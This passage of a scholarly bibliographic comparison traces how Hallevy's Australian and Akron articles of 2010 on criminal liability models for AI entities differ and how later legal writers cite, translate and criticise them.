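| Second model | Natural-probable-consequence | Natural-probable-consequence |
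| Third model | Direct | Direct |
| Usual term | Responsibility | Liability |
| Length | 22 pages (6–27) | 31 pages (171–201) |
| Access | HeinOnline, by subscription; a copy on SSRN | Free from the University of Akron's online repository |

### What the two articles share

This comparison relies on Bar News, whose references cover pages 11 to 21 of the Australian article, and on works that quote or summarise the Akron article. Within those pages the two articles overlap closely. The models come in the same order, and the second almost certainly opens with the same sentence in both. Giannini's thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quotes that sentence from page 181 of the Akron article, where the model assumes "deep involvement of the programmers or users in the AI entity's daily activities". Bar News has the same words but references page 13 of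 the Australian article, and it never cites the Akron article.

Other passages match in substance. Both articles name two candidates for the human offender, the programmer and then the user. Both also end their discussion of the second model with the same two outcomes for the AI entity, depending on whether it was merely an innocent agent.

The page numbers show roughly where the nine-page difference in length comes from. The introduction takes five pages in the Australian article and eight in the Akron one, where it has to include a definition of an AI entity that Hallevy promises in the abstract. The first two models take six pages in one article and seven in the other, which suggests that the two journals print about the same amount of text on a page. The rest, from the third model on, takes 11 pages in the Australian article and about 16 in the Akron one.

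In the Akron article, those last 16 pages include the defences, the sentences for machines and the comparison with corporations. Something there must be shorter or missing in the Australian version, plausibly the discussion of sentencing. Bar News discusses punishment without citing Hallevy and concludes that nobody has offered a satisfactory solution. It also argues that a fine would be of little use because an AI entity is unlikely to own property. The Akron article proposes that the machine can pay in labour, and a writer who had just read that would probably have mentioned it. This is weak evidence, since the writer may have thought the proposal a poor one.

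The Australian article may end with the question "What else is needed?" Cappellini writes that Hallevy's early articles close with it, and his list of Hallevy's articles includes the Australian one. However, he cites only the last page of the Akron article for the question.

Hallevy's third article of 2010, "I, Robot – I, Criminal", appeared in the Syracuse Science & Technology Law Reporter and, at 37 pages, is longer than the other two. In its abstract, Hallevy focuses on robots and asks which laws or ethics should govern their behaviour and whether society can impose criminal liability on them. The screwdriver comparison from the Akron article appears there too.

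### By, via or through another

Hallevy's 2015 book calls the first model "perpetration-through-another", according to Giannini. He went back to "by another" in the 2019 paper and in a 2024 chapter of the same title, which began as a talk at a conference organised at the University of Lisbon. Both the paper and the chapter drop the word "virtual" from the models' names.

These differences in wording don't seem to mark a change of doctrine. The Australian article may mix the terms too, because Bar News cites its pages 12 and 13 for the "perpetrator-via-another" under the heading "perpetration-by-another". Bar News also switches from "responsibility" to "liability" when summarizing page 16 on the machine. A reader searching for the theory should try all three prepositions.

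The order of the models may matter more. In both 2010 articles, the model that treats the machine itself as guilty comes last, after two that place responsibility on a human. Giannini lists this direct liability model first in the 2015 book, where it covers cases in which the system decides to commit an offence based on its own experience or calculations. That order is more natural for a book about machines as offenders, but it makes the theory look more radical than it did in 2010.

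Giannini reads Hallevy as leaving pure negligence to the ordinary law and keeping the second model for "unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event", a phrase from the book. This reading would solve the problem of the model's two rules, but it does not fit one of the book's examples, in which a medical system misdiagnoses a patient, who dies after the wrong treatment. Hallevy suggests that probable-consequence liability may apply to the programmer, although this programmer planned no crime.

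### The Australian Bar article

Among the works that cite the Australian article, the Bar News piece makes by far the most use of it. Nine of its 43 footnotes refer to the article, more than twice as many as refer to any other work. Its title also takes the phrase "Machina sapiens criminalis" from Hallevy's 2015 book. The writer found the phrase in an article by Nora Osmani and credits it in the text only to "one commentator". The text first names Hallevy about a page later, without identifying him as that commentator.

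It is unclear who wrote the piece. The name Rocco Fazzari appears alone between the second and third models, where a journal might credit an illustration, so he is more likely to be the illustrator than the author.

The writer's main contribution is to find Australian law for Hallevy's American categories. For the first model, the writer uses the High Court of Australia's description of innocent agency in *Pinkstone v R* (2004), which already covers a programmer who uses a robot. For the second, the writer replaces the American accomplice rule with manslaughter by criminal negligence, which makes the model usable in an Australian court but drops the harsher half of the model.

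The writer cites no Australian authority for the third model. The nearest thing is the law on corporations, which the writer treats as an obvious parallel. According to Bar News, the Australian Law Reform Commission observed that corporate criminal responsibility has a distinct purpose only if ideas of retribution and denunciation can apply to a corporation. The writer infers that an AI entity would likewise have to be capable of moral blame. This creates a difficulty for Hallevy, whose direct responsibility model has no such requirement. The article sets out that model a few paragraphs later but never addresses the conflict.

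The article then discusses a separate paper on driverless vehicles, in which Hallevy argues that there is no reason to exempt them from criminal liability. The writer accepts this in theory but worries about proving an opaque system's mental element. The writer considers two remedies, regulating how transparent AI systems must be and imposing strict liability for the harm they cause, but rejects both as incomplete and likely to stifle innovation.

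The writer thinks that doing nothing, and treating each malfunction as bad luck, would become politically unpalatable. The examples are commercial: an automated lender whose approvals have a discriminatory effect, retailers whose pricing algorithms settle on the same inflated price, and a delivery company's self-driving truck that hits a jaywalker. The writer ends by calling for a coordinated inquiry like the one into corporate crime, but does not recommend that Australia adopt Hallevy's models or say whether a court could convict a machine today.

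Bar News also calls the Australian article "one of the more influential works in this area". That description fits the three models, but most of the evidence for their influence concerns the Akron article and the books.

### Lighter citations

Ahern, Krook, and Freitas and colleagues also cite the Australian article, but far less closely than the piece in the Australian Bar's journal, which draws on it page by page.

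Two longer studies of Hallevy's ideas cite "Virtual Criminal Responsibility" without discussing it. Cappellini lists it in a footnote with five of Hallevy's other articles, then takes his account of the theory from the Akron article and the 2015 book. In her thesis, Giannini lists it as a 2011 paper on SSRN and doesn't mention that a journal published it. She says most of her discussion will focus on the 2015 book, though her description of the models follows the structure of the Akron article.

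The book gives her a stronger version of the theory to criticize than the 22-page article does. In one example, a robot guard detects a movement, asks the intruder to identify himself, and compares the face and voice with those in its memory. Unlike a human guard, it never falls asleep, and Hallevy concludes that machines can meet the law's test of awareness better than people can. For intention, he relies on a presumption the law already applies to humans, that someone who acts while foreseeing a result as very likely intended it. A system that calculates that a result is very likely and goes ahead would satisfy the same presumption.

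In *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto penale*, Basile shows how the question spread among Italian criminal lawyers. He turns Cappellini's Latin formula, *machina delinquere non potest* ("a machine cannot commit a crime"), into a question by removing the "not". He then asks whether an algorithm can be negligent or act with intent, and reports, with an exclamation mark, that some people say yes.

### How readers received the Akron article

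The Akron article has circulated more widely. Müslüm Fincan translated it into Turkish in 2018, keeping the subtitle about science fiction and legal social control. Zhao Zengtian of Tongji University produced a Chinese translation whose title means "the criminal liability of artificial intelligence entities", so the original is very probably the Akron article. Hallevy mentions translations into both languages in the abstract of his 2019 paper but doesn't say which articles were translated.

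Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, a Lagos lawyer and a law professor at Nnamdi Azikiwe University, have also written a critique devoted entirely to the models in "Virtual Criminal Responsibility." They call the article a "seminal study" and take all three models from it. They also cite the Syracuse article, but not the Australian one. Near the start they ask whether Nigerian lawmakers would need new laws, but they discuss no Nigerian statute or judgment, so their article does less to relate Hallevy's work to a national legal system than the one in the Australian Bar's journal.

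Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam's verdict on Hallevy's models is unclear. In the abstract they call the models novel but insufficient, and in the main text they call them a good starting point that needs a review of existing criminal law. Yet they conclude that the legal and technological means already exist for AI entities to count as actors in criminal justice, provided the entities have self-awareness, self-consciousness and free will. Hallevy requires none of these, so this condition puts the two writers closer to his opponents than their conclusion suggests.

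Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam's objection about large teams of programmers is also older than their article. Giannini quotes an almost identical sentence, on the difficulty of attributing each line of code to an individual, from a 2017 thesis by D. J. J. Kim at Victoria University of Wellington. Kim also complains that Hallevy neglects hardware manufacturers. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam credit the point about code to another writer, Beard, and Kim may have drawn on him too. Either way, the article and the thesis should not count as independent criticisms.

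Giannini calls Hallevy the predecessor of almost all discussions of AI criminal liability, which is true of the recent debate. But Cappellini traces the question of whether machines can be criminally liable to German legal writing of the late nineteenth century, including an 1898 book on the misuse of automatic machines that firmly rejected the idea.

The Australian article has had much less attention, probably in part because the Akron article is free to access. Access can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Australian article has a copy on SSRN. The titles may matter as much. Someone searching for "artificial intelligence" and "criminal liability" will find the Akron article at once, while "Virtual Criminal Responsibility" contains neither phrase and sounds like a paper about online games. The conflicting dates and page numbers probably didn't help either.

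Hallevy has not done much to promote "Virtual Criminal Responsibility." His 2024 chapter cites four of his books and none of the 2010 articles, which sends new readers to the books. This doesn't explain the citation gap between the two articles, since the chapter omits the Akron article too. But readers who already have the Akron article have little reason to also cite a shorter version with the same three models.
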